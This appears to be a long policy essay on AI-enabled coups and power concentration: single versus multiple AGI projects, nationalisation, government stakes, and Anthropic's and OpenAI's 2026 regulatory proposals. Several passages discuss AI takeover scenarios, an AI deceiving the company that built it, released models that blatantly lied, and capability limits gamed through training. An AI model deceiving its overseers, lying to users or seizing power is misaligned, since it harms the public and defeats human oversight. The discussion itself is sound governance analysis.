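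A determined leader could cancel many of these measures. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if it were easy, and that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent. It gives the example of contract terms between a government and an AI company, which it also considers an especially promising way to share power between them. The dispute over Claude has since shown how weak such terms can be. The Pentagon couldn't rewrite Anthropic's contract alone, but it could switch to suppliers that accepted the terms it wanted.

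Training AI to obey the law also has drawbacks. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson conceded that an automated army could enforce today's law too rigidly, and that building one would mean deciding in advance which side it would take in a constitutional crisis.

Some safeguards against one group strengthen another. Hadshar gave two examples in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Audits for secret loyalties would stop a company from planning a coup, but would also stop a well-meaning company from building in a hidden way to disable systems that a government was abusing. Government oversight of AI companies makes a corporate coup harder but may help officials misuse the companies' AI. Oversight by a legislature and courts carries less of this risk than oversight by a president's appointees.

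### Missing abilities, small leads and disobedient AI

Forethought agrees that the necessary AI doesn't exist yet, but argues for preparing now because many researchers and industry leaders think it could plausibly arrive within five to ten years, and good rules take time to design. AI has since become much better at breaking into networks, but no country has a robot army that could replace its soldiers. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing power by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI that acts on its own, but a human plotter would also have to overcome a real army.

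Another objection is that no company has a large enough lead over its rivals to seize power. Arms manufacturers have made powerful weapons for generations, and Davidson knew of none that had used them to take over its own country. He told AXRP that a company would have needed the army's soldiers to operate the weapons and other companies to conspire with it. Robots would remove the need for soldiers, and a large lead in AI could leave one company designing most of the weapons. Forethought expects such a lead if AI speeds up AI research or the government merges the leading projects.

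Publicly available open models have stayed only a few months behind the best released models, which makes a coup by a company look unlikely for now, although companies may have much better models that they haven't released. The narrow gap offers little reassurance about heads of state. A president with a loyal robot army wouldn't need better AI than everyone else, because the advantage would come from the army.

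The remaining objection is that AI may seize power for itself, which would make human plotters the smaller worry. Davidson ranked AI takeover as the more important risk, but he thought extra work on preventing coups would do more good because so few people were doing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* treats takeover by humans as a separate problem that controllable AI wouldn't solve. Obedient AI may obey the wrong person, and if developers wrongly believe they have made AI obedient, a plotter might still win a coup and then lose power to the AI.

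Filan suggested that plotters should be frightened, because a company that could make an AI deceive everyone else would have reason to wonder whether the AI was deceiving the company too. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company might have much better tests for deception than outsiders, but he accepted that fear of disobedient AI could discourage a company from rushing its systems into the armed forces. This fear would deter only plotters who take the danger seriously, and the most reckless are the least likely to do so.

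### What Claude Mythos changed

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was skilled at finding security flaws. A month later, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post, called Mythos the first model to make a coup by hacking feel like a near-term threat. It argues that fewer people would now be needed to cause serious disruption, which a small group might exploit during a political crisis. Disruption alone would not give that group command of the army. The post's claim is also weaker than Forethought's, whose hacking scenario requires armed forces that already depend on autonomous weapons.

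Anthropic first shared Mythos with selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Forethought had recommended something similar for AI that is good at hacking, but also wanted several parties to monitor how the defenders used it. The forum post approves of the head start but objects that one company decided whose systems mattered enough to protect. A reader argued in reply that secrecy made matters worse, because a unique and powerful tool gives governments and plotters a reason to take control of the company that has it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also argues that the restrictions are excessive, because they leave power over AI with a few Silicon Valley companies.

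Anthropic didn't keep this advantage to itself for long. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos within weeks, and by December OpenAI had models at least as good at breaking into networks. A few rival organisations with similar abilities are safer than one, because each can notice and resist what the others do. But the public and most legislators still depend on those organisations to tell them what the newest models can do.

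### Concentration without a coup

A small group could also gain this much power without breaking the law. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two gradual routes. The economic one begins with the danger Carvalho described, that a government will have less reason to care what its citizens want once it no longer needs their work or taxes.

In the extreme case, a company with a monopoly on the best AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it produced 1% of the world's output, more than any company does today, and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would produce more than the rest of the world combined after about 12 years, and 99% of the world's output after about 24. The company would have to keep its monopoly the whole time, but rivals now catch up within months, and governments can tax it or break it up.

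The other route is epistemic interference, meaning anything that damages people's ability to understand events and act together. AI companies and officials may hide what they are doing, and events may move too fast for people to follow without AI advisers. Those advisers could be biased towards the companies that made them, by design or because of careless training. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company holds three of the nine seats on a government AI council and also supplies the council's AI. When the president proposes to block the company's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal is quietly dropped, so the company's executives don't need to seize control of the council, although they could.

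Qureshi doubted that Americans would give up political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar answered that they would probably keep the vote. In her scenario, parties would use the big companies' AI to choose candidates, who would compete over how much money to hand out, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. She thought journalists and judges were a more important check than the general public, and worried about where they would get their information.

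Company leaders are better placed for these routes than for a coup, because the routes don't require command of an army. There is also no obvious moment for a court or a general to intervene. 80,000 Hours grants that AI could help large numbers of people to organise, and that voters, the press and existing institutions may adapt in time. If they don't, the result could be very hard to reverse. Hadshar pointed out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a group that controlled the whole world would have no rivals.

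## Whether one AI project is safer than several

Rivals with AI of similar quality could make it harder for a company or agency to seize power with AI. They could examine its models, supply customers it had cut off, and recognise abuses that outsiders lacked the expertise to notice. Neither a private monopoly nor a military one would face these checks, so the number of frontier projects and their independence from one another might matter more than whether companies or governments own them.

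Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They define centralising as merging the existing Western projects, or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one project does pre-training. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as American.

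Under this definition, several companies that need a regulator's permission for each training run still count as several projects. In the forum discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a reader objected that rules that strict would amount to centralisation anyway. But a regulator that can forbid a training run doesn't possess the resulting model, so the distinction is worth keeping.

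### Racing between companies and with China

Competition gives companies a reason to release models quickly and neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western competitors. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect less racing, though perhaps not much less. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also make AI safer if companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, or win customers with safer products.

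Readers doubted that last benefit most. In 2025, one reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including that reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. The person defending several projects accepted this but doubted that a government project would do better by default. They had also become more worried about racing, and now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

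The effect on racing with China is harder to predict, though Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race. Pooling American chips could reduce the pressure to race if it lengthened the US lead, because a country with a large lead has time to pause and test its systems. But they list several reasons why it might not. China could centralise too, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project. And if Washington had set up the project to beat China, the project's leaders would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, however large their lead.

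Readers disagreed about how much a merger would slow research. One cited nuclear fusion, arguing that progress became very slow after most of the funding went to ever larger versions of a single reactor design. Another replied that fusion probably had to wait for better magnets and electronics anyway. A slowdown could also be welcome, since it would leave more time for safety research. The authors conceded that they had counted it only as a drawback.

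*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out assumptions that the case for racing depends on. One is that whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Another is that a rival is also racing, or soon will be. If China isn't racing, merging American AI projects to win a race could start one.

### Theft of model weights

A single project would have fewer systems to secure, more money to secure them, and closer help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might come before its defences were ready. If it employed enough people, it could be harder to guard than the companies it replaced. Spies would have 300 people to try to recruit at three laboratories with 100 employees each, but a crash programme might employ 1,000. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would make model weights harder to steal but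 increase the motive to steal them, and they don't know which effect is larger. They expect centralising to protect the weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill and the strongest reasons to keep trying.

Some readers thought this underrated the danger of having several targets, because a thief needs to break into only the weakest. In one reader's hypothetical example, thieves have a 50% chance of success against a single project. If they instead divide their effort among three and have a 33% chance against each, they have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one. A theft from the weakest company may matter less if its models are worse, but then the companies are unequal and can't balance one another's power very well.

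The authors replied that each project only has to be secure enough, and that the government could probably protect between two and five of them against hostile states, though this would take a lot of work. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security, and only the top two are meant to stop a determined state. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company had reached the third level by September 2024.

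### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson are confident that a single project would concentrate power more than several would, but not about how much more. It would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no Western rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose it. Competing companies have to offer customers good models at reasonable prices, which gives the rest of society some of the same abilities. A single project would have less reason to sell its best models and could keep them for itself. It would probably also work more closely with the White House than any one of several projects would, because the president has limited time.

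Designing the project well could reduce these dangers. The law could require it to let many companies sell its models, forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies, and make it disclose what its AI can do. But a monopoly's customers can't leave for a competitor if it stops serving them, so only enforcement would hold it to these rules. The paper found no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring them once it had become very powerful.

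*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that if one institution held that much power, people would fight to lead it, and the most ruthless would have an advantage. Large institutions also tend to drift from their purpose and stagnate. These problems can arise in a company or a ministry, which supports the view that the number of AI projects matters.

### How the verdict depends on AI takeover

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising is probably net bad because it would concentrate power further. They are more certain that nobody should be very confident it would be good. They would change their minds if, for example, only a single project could be made secure, regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or somebody found a robust way to limit a monopoly. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between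 them. The number of projects is therefore a weaker guide to safety than the opening argument suggests.

One reader objected that the verdict depends entirely on a low estimate of the risk that AI systems will seize power for themselves. The authors put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10% and hadn't modelled how that risk trades off against the risk of people abusing power.

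Suppose there are two equally bad possible disasters, AI takeover and a permanent seizure of power by a few people, and at most one of them can happen. The total risk is then the sum of their probabilities.

| Invented case | AI takeover | Permanent seizure of power | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| One project | 8% | 7% | 15% |
| One project that prevents more takeovers | 4% | 7% | 11% |

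In the second row, centralising lowers the risk of takeover by two percentage points but raises the risk from people by four, so several projects are safer. In the third row, it lowers the risk of takeover by six points, so a single project is safer. The two arrangements would be equally safe if a single project cut the risk of takeover to 6%.

Someone who thinks takeover is more likely can reach the opposite conclusion while agreeing about everything else. The single project in the second row reduces takeover risk by a fifth. If that risk were 30% with several projects, the same proportional cut would lower it to 24%. The totals would then be 33% for several projects and 31% for one.

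The comparison also depends on assuming that the disasters are equally bad. The reader who raised the objection would prefer almost any group of people in charge to humanity losing control. If a seizure of power were half as bad as an AI takeover, the first two rows would tie, at the equivalent of an 11.5% risk of takeover. The authors replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. They also pointed out that centralising might increase the risk of takeover by intensifying the race with China. In that case, even a very high estimate of the danger from AI would be no reason to centralise.

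### Two arguments for central control

Each project is another chance for something to go badly wrong. A reader of the Forethought analysis compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous systems. If one dangerous system could do irreparable harm, humanity should draw as few balls as possible. If each project had an independent 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14% with three projects and about 26% with six.

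The calculation exaggerates the danger if the projects use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together. It also leaves out the good that one careful project could do for the rest. A defender of having several projects argued that a careful one might find a reliable way to control AI, or demonstrate a danger so clearly that every company had to respond. The first reader doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable secrets. Evidence of danger seems easier to share than a method, since a company could publish it without revealing how to build a better model. But the defender accepted that a single project might be safer once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

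The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* predicts that advanced AI will make some weapons cheap to build and almost impossible to defend against. For example, an attacker could release two engineered pandemics at once, while a defender would have to prepare for every possible one. Deterrence gets harder as more people have such weapons, and training a given AI system gets cheaper every year, so governments would have to stop the spread early. The post therefore calls for a central authority to remove or restrict dangerous abilities before anyone else can use the most powerful AI. The public could still use AI for purposes such as developing medicines, but not to make a bioweapon.

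The author thinks people could live well under such a monopoly because AI would create so much wealth that a few generous people among the rulers could support everyone else at little cost to themselves. A reader replied that many people want power over others more than they want to be generous. The reader argued that ordinary people gained political rights partly because firearms let them threaten the powerful, so cheap offensive weapons would protect them again.

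The reader's warning about rulers is more persuasive than the remedy. Unlike a musket, a pandemic can't be aimed at a particular soldier, and it would kill the people it was supposed to protect. But countering the danger from cheap weapons doesn't require a single developer, because a government could screen the models of several licensed companies. A Western monopoly wouldn't be enough either, since Chinese open-weight models are close behind. Central control would have to include China, and the post's author expects the American and Chinese governments to share it.

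### Is centralisation inevitable?

Some people favour a well-designed single project because they think centralisation is inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson reject three arguments for this view, though they agree that if centralisation were certain, it would be better to work on a good version early.

The first argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. One reply is that rising costs reduce the number of projects but needn't reduce it to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also works against monopoly. So far, investors have kept funding several frontier companies despite rising costs.

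Another argument is that the leader will use AI to improve its own AI until nobody can catch up. The authors take this danger seriously but think governments could prevent it. They suggest that outsiders oversee how the leader trains and uses its models, and that the leader be required to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, a measure that includes improvements in method. These measures would need a government willing to act before the leader became too strong, and even then the leader would be hugely powerful.

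Finally, national security will draw the government in, as the authors also expect, but a government can work through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. Events in 2026 fit their view. Washington switched off one company's models, punished that company for refusing contract terms and bought from its competitor, while the leading companies remained separate.

### When ownership matters more than numbers

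If one project did pull far ahead, the others could no longer restrain it, and much would depend on who controlled it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI gains such a large advantage that it effectively becomes a world government. A company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its home government starts with much greater force and can step in. But if a company succeeded, its chief executive might become a dictator, or its largest shareholders might rule everyone else. Democracies have at least some experience of governing people, which corporate boards were not designed to do.

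The note therefore finds that taking this possibility seriously makes government leadership more attractive than private leadership, and several democratic governments more attractive than one, because the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian. The note sets aside many other considerations, so this isn't an overall verdict. But it does limit the claim that the number of projects matters more than who owns them, which is much more convincing while several projects are closely matched than after one has pulled far ahead.

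Several AI projects can also be less independent of each other than they seem. The Pentagon requires every AI supplier to accept any lawful use, so having several suppliers doesn't give the public several sets of limits on military AI. Companies that rent computers from the same few owners could lose access to them at the same time.

### Who could overrule the controller

Some proposals combine features of one project and several. They differ most in who could stop the people in charge.

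| Design | Who would run it | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| A central project limited to basic training | The project's managers | The outside body that enforced the limits |
| A central government project with safety features | Project leaders and the executive branch | A civilian board, on technical safety only |
| A US-led allied partnership | The US government, with companies | Nobody directly, though allies and companies could withdraw |
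| Widely held companies | Executives and directors | Shareholders, and the government of the country where the company is based |

The first design would let a central project do only pre-training, safety tests and the work these require. In a longer version from the forum discussion, more than five companies would adapt the resulting model for particular uses and sell access to it. The central project couldn't sell services, charge monopoly prices or lobby politicians, and Western companies wouldn't race to train the largest model. But the companies would depend on the project for their basic product, which would make it hard for them to challenge it. The project would also be allowed to build AI agents that do AI research, which could put it further ahead of everyone else. The proposal includes close monitoring but doesn't specify who would do it. According to the proposal, nobody has yet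 worked out whether the limits would hold.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to make a government project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts. The technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to go on at four points: before a large training run, after pre-training, before staff used a new model internally and before the model received wider permissions. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Even junior technical staff could halt a training run, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt, but the board would decide when training could resume.

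These powers are unusually strong compared with those of the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, which can only make recommendations. But the AI board would judge whether a model was technically safe and, as far as possible, leave decisions about the model's strategic use to others. If a president wanted to use a well-tested model against political opponents, the board would have no clear authority to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from the proposal's scope. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling also makes it doubtful that Congress could protect board members from dismissal.

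Haydn Belfield proposes the allied partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would resemble the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which the United States led, allies shared the costs and private contractors did the work. Belfield ranks it against a private project and a purely national one, using judgement rather than measurement. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostile races, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility.

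The United States would consult the other members but make the decisions. The allies' influence would come from what they could withhold, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips, and British and Canadian researchers. They would have influence while the project still needed new chips, but much less once the United States had a finished AGI in data centres on its own soil.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to close that gap. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding countries. With the nine founders it suggests, any four could block such a decision. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every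 founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders.

The note tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. Its author expects most of the gains to come from combining a monopoly on developing AGI, which would give the members time to slow down, with limits that make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The author sees more benefit in a monopoly than Hadshar and Davidson do, although Forethought published both analyses, but also worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power and isn't sure the plan is better than well-regulated private companies.

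The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep AI in private hands but spread ownership much more widely. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AI companies. Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether one company would be better than several. A company's home government could block a dangerous product or halt development, but would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom calls this a kind of dual veto, since neither could do everything it wanted alone.

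Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership of an AI project would be fairer to the world than an American government project, which would leave out about 96% of humanity. He estimates a Gini coefficient of about 0.96 for the government project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, on a scale from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has everything). Both figures are very unequal, and owning shares doesn't guarantee influence. Anthropic's public shareholders, for example, can't normally outvote its founders. Bostrom's model would also allow founders to hold shares that carry a thousand votes each.

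The government's promise is another weak point. If AI progress became very fast, ordinary regulation would be too slow, and Bostrom thinks officials might need to work inside the company or form a partnership with it. The closer they came to running the company, the less it could act as a separate check on them. Foreign investors would also have reason to doubt Washington's assurances after the June 2026 directive barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would stop unless enough of those countries regularly sent a signal to continue. Those countries could then enforce the promise themselves, but only if Washington first agreed to install the system.

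## Which policies answer which danger

Nobody has built any of these international projects, but Congress, the White House and the companies are already arguing over measures for today's industry. A single clause can weaken a company and strengthen the president, so it helps to ask whether each proposal reduces private power and whether it adds to executive or military power. Executive power here means the power of the president and the departments the president directs.

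Giving a government the power to block a model's release is usually safer than giving it control of the company, because officials who control the company can use the model to spy, persuade or attack. Blocking a release doesn't give officials the model, although they can bargain with the company by threatening to do it.

### Public ownership

In an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders say they would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if they failed financially. They propose splitting each company in two. National laboratories that answer to Congress would take over research and products, while local or regional owners would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, under strict price rules.

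Regional ownership would do the most to keep AI out of a president's hands, because officials who wanted to misuse the data centres would have to compel many separate owners. Beyond that and congressional oversight, the essay offers little protection. It proposes no rule against military use and no limit on a president's power to direct the laboratories. Schneier and Sanders want to turn the companies into "US government agencies", and the president can now dismiss the heads of most such agencies. Calling them national laboratories would not prevent military use either, since Los Alamos is a national laboratory and designs nuclear weapons. One reader of the essay predicted that the current administration would use the laboratories for authoritarian control.

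The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalise the AI companies without waiting for them to fail. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be allowed to keep. Some readers took this as a call for a bailout. Three days later, he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing, unlike the French owners whom the state paid heavily when it nationalised their companies in the 1980s.

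Price explains much of the difference between the two plans. At its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI alone would cost more than four times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give for Congress's research and development portfolio. Schneier and Sanders would avoid that cost by waiting for a collapse, and Ackerman would avoid it by not paying the owners. But the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so Ackerman's plan would probably fail in court.

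Ackerman worries that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, and calls nationalisation a question of sovereignty that "the people must win". He suggests using the Defense Production Act, which would put the companies under the president, the office that most needs a check. A new statute could give them to another public body, but the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling makes it hard to design a body that a president couldn't control.

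Both plans also depend on the researchers staying. Schneier and Sanders would pay civil service salaries and accept that some staff would leave. If the best researchers went to Google, private power would move there instead of disappearing.

### Government shareholdings

In June 2026 President Trump said he would meet the top "12 or 15 executives" in AI to discuss "giving back something to the public", and that the public would then "become very rich". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) values the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered at about $42.6 billion. That is about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. Even the 50% stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would come to only about $1,250 each.

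According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), OpenAI discussed the offer while Washington was scrutinizing AI companies over the misuse of advanced models and who would benefit from the industry's huge valuations. Techdirt sees the stake as a payment for being left alone. Nothing public proves that, but a company under investigation has an obvious reason to make the government a partner.

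A small stake in an AI company gives the government a financial interest in the company's success but hardly any oversight, because ordinary shares don't let their owner inspect a model or stop its release. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict of interest this creates for regulators. If an official's decision to block a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4 billion on its 5% stake.

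A golden share would give the government real influence over an AI company, but the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel shows that the president would exercise that influence. Any stake strong enough to restrain the company would therefore also strengthen the president.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such deals overlook their "civic dividends". Their case would be stronger for a fund with an independent board that published its votes and regularly told citizens what the companies were doing than it is for a stake that the White House negotiates privately with companies it also regulates.

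The same problem is more acute with military shareholdings, because the Pentagon would be buying from companies it partly owned. In June, a Senate defence panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's direct investments, an oversight board and compulsory briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Those measures would help Congress find out about a conflict of interest but would not remove it.

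### Antitrust and public computing

Antitrust law can reduce private power without putting the state in charge of a company. A court could stop a cloud provider from buying an AI developer that rents its computing power, or order a company to sell part of its business. The president has some influence over which companies the government sues, and can now dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. But a judge has to agree before the government can block a purchase or force a sale, so antitrust adds much less to executive power than state ownership does.

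Antitrust enforcement is slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. Antitrust is therefore better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as the concentrated ownership of computing power, than to a developer that is suddenly far ahead.

Antitrust law can also conflict with safety. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, which includes agreeing to release products more slowly, so a voluntary slowdown might need an exemption. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The objection has some merit, because Carvalho's hold-up scenario works only if the leading companies act together or have a large lead. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, so that the companies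 would not need to negotiate with each other.

Public computing would give universities and small firms another place to rent computing power. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, and that the United States has long run public supercomputing centres. Public computing wouldn't produce another frontier company, because no plausible programme would match the $417 billion Anthropic has committed to future leases. It could still let outsiders run open-weight models and check the companies' claims about them. Whoever allocates the computing time could favour political friends, which is a good reason to leave that job to several regional bodies instead of one federal department.

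### Amodei's plan for legislation

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published an outline for a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause but wants development to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its main demands:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
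- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, for loss of human control, and for other national security risks. The government could block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
- A much stronger new model couldn't help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
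- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Rules on how companies use their own AI models internally would cover the unreleased models that Trump's voluntary scheme misses. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

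Of everything in the plan, the power to block training would most reduce private power and most increase executive power. Suppose a company refused a Pentagon contract term just when it needed approval for its next model. Officials could find that the model needed more study, without having to invoke a rarely used procurement law, and the company would lose its lead while it disputed the finding.

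Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June he had also warned against overly broad regulatory power, and the unexplained directive against Anthropic that month is an example of what he wants to avoid. A useful process would at least require written evidence from a tester outside the White House, a quick hearing before a judge, and an expiry date for each order. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic rested partly on steps that officials had skipped, so procedure can restrain them. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to officials in the other case, which suggests that judges may not look closely when officials cite national security.

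Ackerman reports that a draft bill Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which seems unfair because ordinary liability would still apply to smaller harms. The better criticism is that the threshold counts only casualties and monetary damage, so it might not cover a model that secretly helped one faction win an election.

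In June, OpenAI proposed a milder system than the framework Anthropic published eight days later. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, while OpenAI's plan wouldn't let an outside evaluator block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two and adds that most of what OpenAI's system would need, including institutions to assess the models, doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's plan would give officials less power to abuse, but it would leave the final decision on deployment with the company.

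### What a waiting period would do

Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a stronger model to help build the next one. This policy most directly addresses the fear that a leader will use AI to pull away from everyone else. The wait is about as long as the 93-day gap between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight one. If the policy exempted followers' models because they no longer exceeded the frontier, a rival could have an equally good AI research assistant at about the time the leader could start using its own.

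That comparison is rough because Raschka's figure leaves out unreleased models. The rule would also need inspectors, because a company could break it without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days and has delayed training its next model from November to January. The 14-day wait gives the company time for tests but is too short for a rival to catch up.

A waiting period for much stronger AI models adds little to executive power if the law fixes its length, but it adds more if an official decides which models qualify.

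People who object to slowing down usually point to China. Amodei would pair the rules with tighter controls on chips, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better protection for model weights, and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). But Chinese open-weight models are one reason American companies can't charge whatever they like, so measures that hold those models back would also give Anthropic and OpenAI more power over their customers.

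### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its interests. He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

The charge is partly right. A risk assessment costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and a newcomer would have to pay for it before earning much. But Amodei's principles concern frontier models, which few small firms can afford to train. The heavier duties in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in applying that law to affect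 AI governance well beyond California.

Exempting small developers could leave out smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, which VandeHei and Allen note have long worried safety advocates. But if Congress extended the full rules to small developers, Sacks's objection would become much stronger. A threshold based on what a model can do, with simple tests for small developers, would be fairer than one based on revenue alone, though harder to administer.

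Sacks prefers product liability to official approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The European Union's strict liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026. Liability has the advantage that victims and judges enforce it, so a president gains no power from it. Its two large gaps are that it compensates people only after the damage, which is no use if nobody can undo the result, and that it needs a victim who can trace the harm. If a company quietly gained political influence through its models, it would harm everyone a little, but a court could not put a value on any one person's harm.

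### OpenAI's limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before they cross each limit. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding.

A common ceiling would reduce private power by stopping any one company from getting too far ahead. Its effect would depend on who decided whether the safeguards were adequate. If the companies decided together, they would have a forum for coordinating their releases, which would raise antitrust problems. If officials decided, they would gain another power to block releases. An agreement among laboratories also wouldn't bind a government project. If the Pentagon could go past a ceiling that companies respected,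 the agreement would shift power towards the military.

Limiting AI capability also raises a measurement problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It equals the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

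Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers could hold the score steady while improving the model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan is a competitor, but his objection is sound. Predicting text well and breaking into a network are different skills, so a limit on the first would give false assurance about the second.

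On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given access to outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company.

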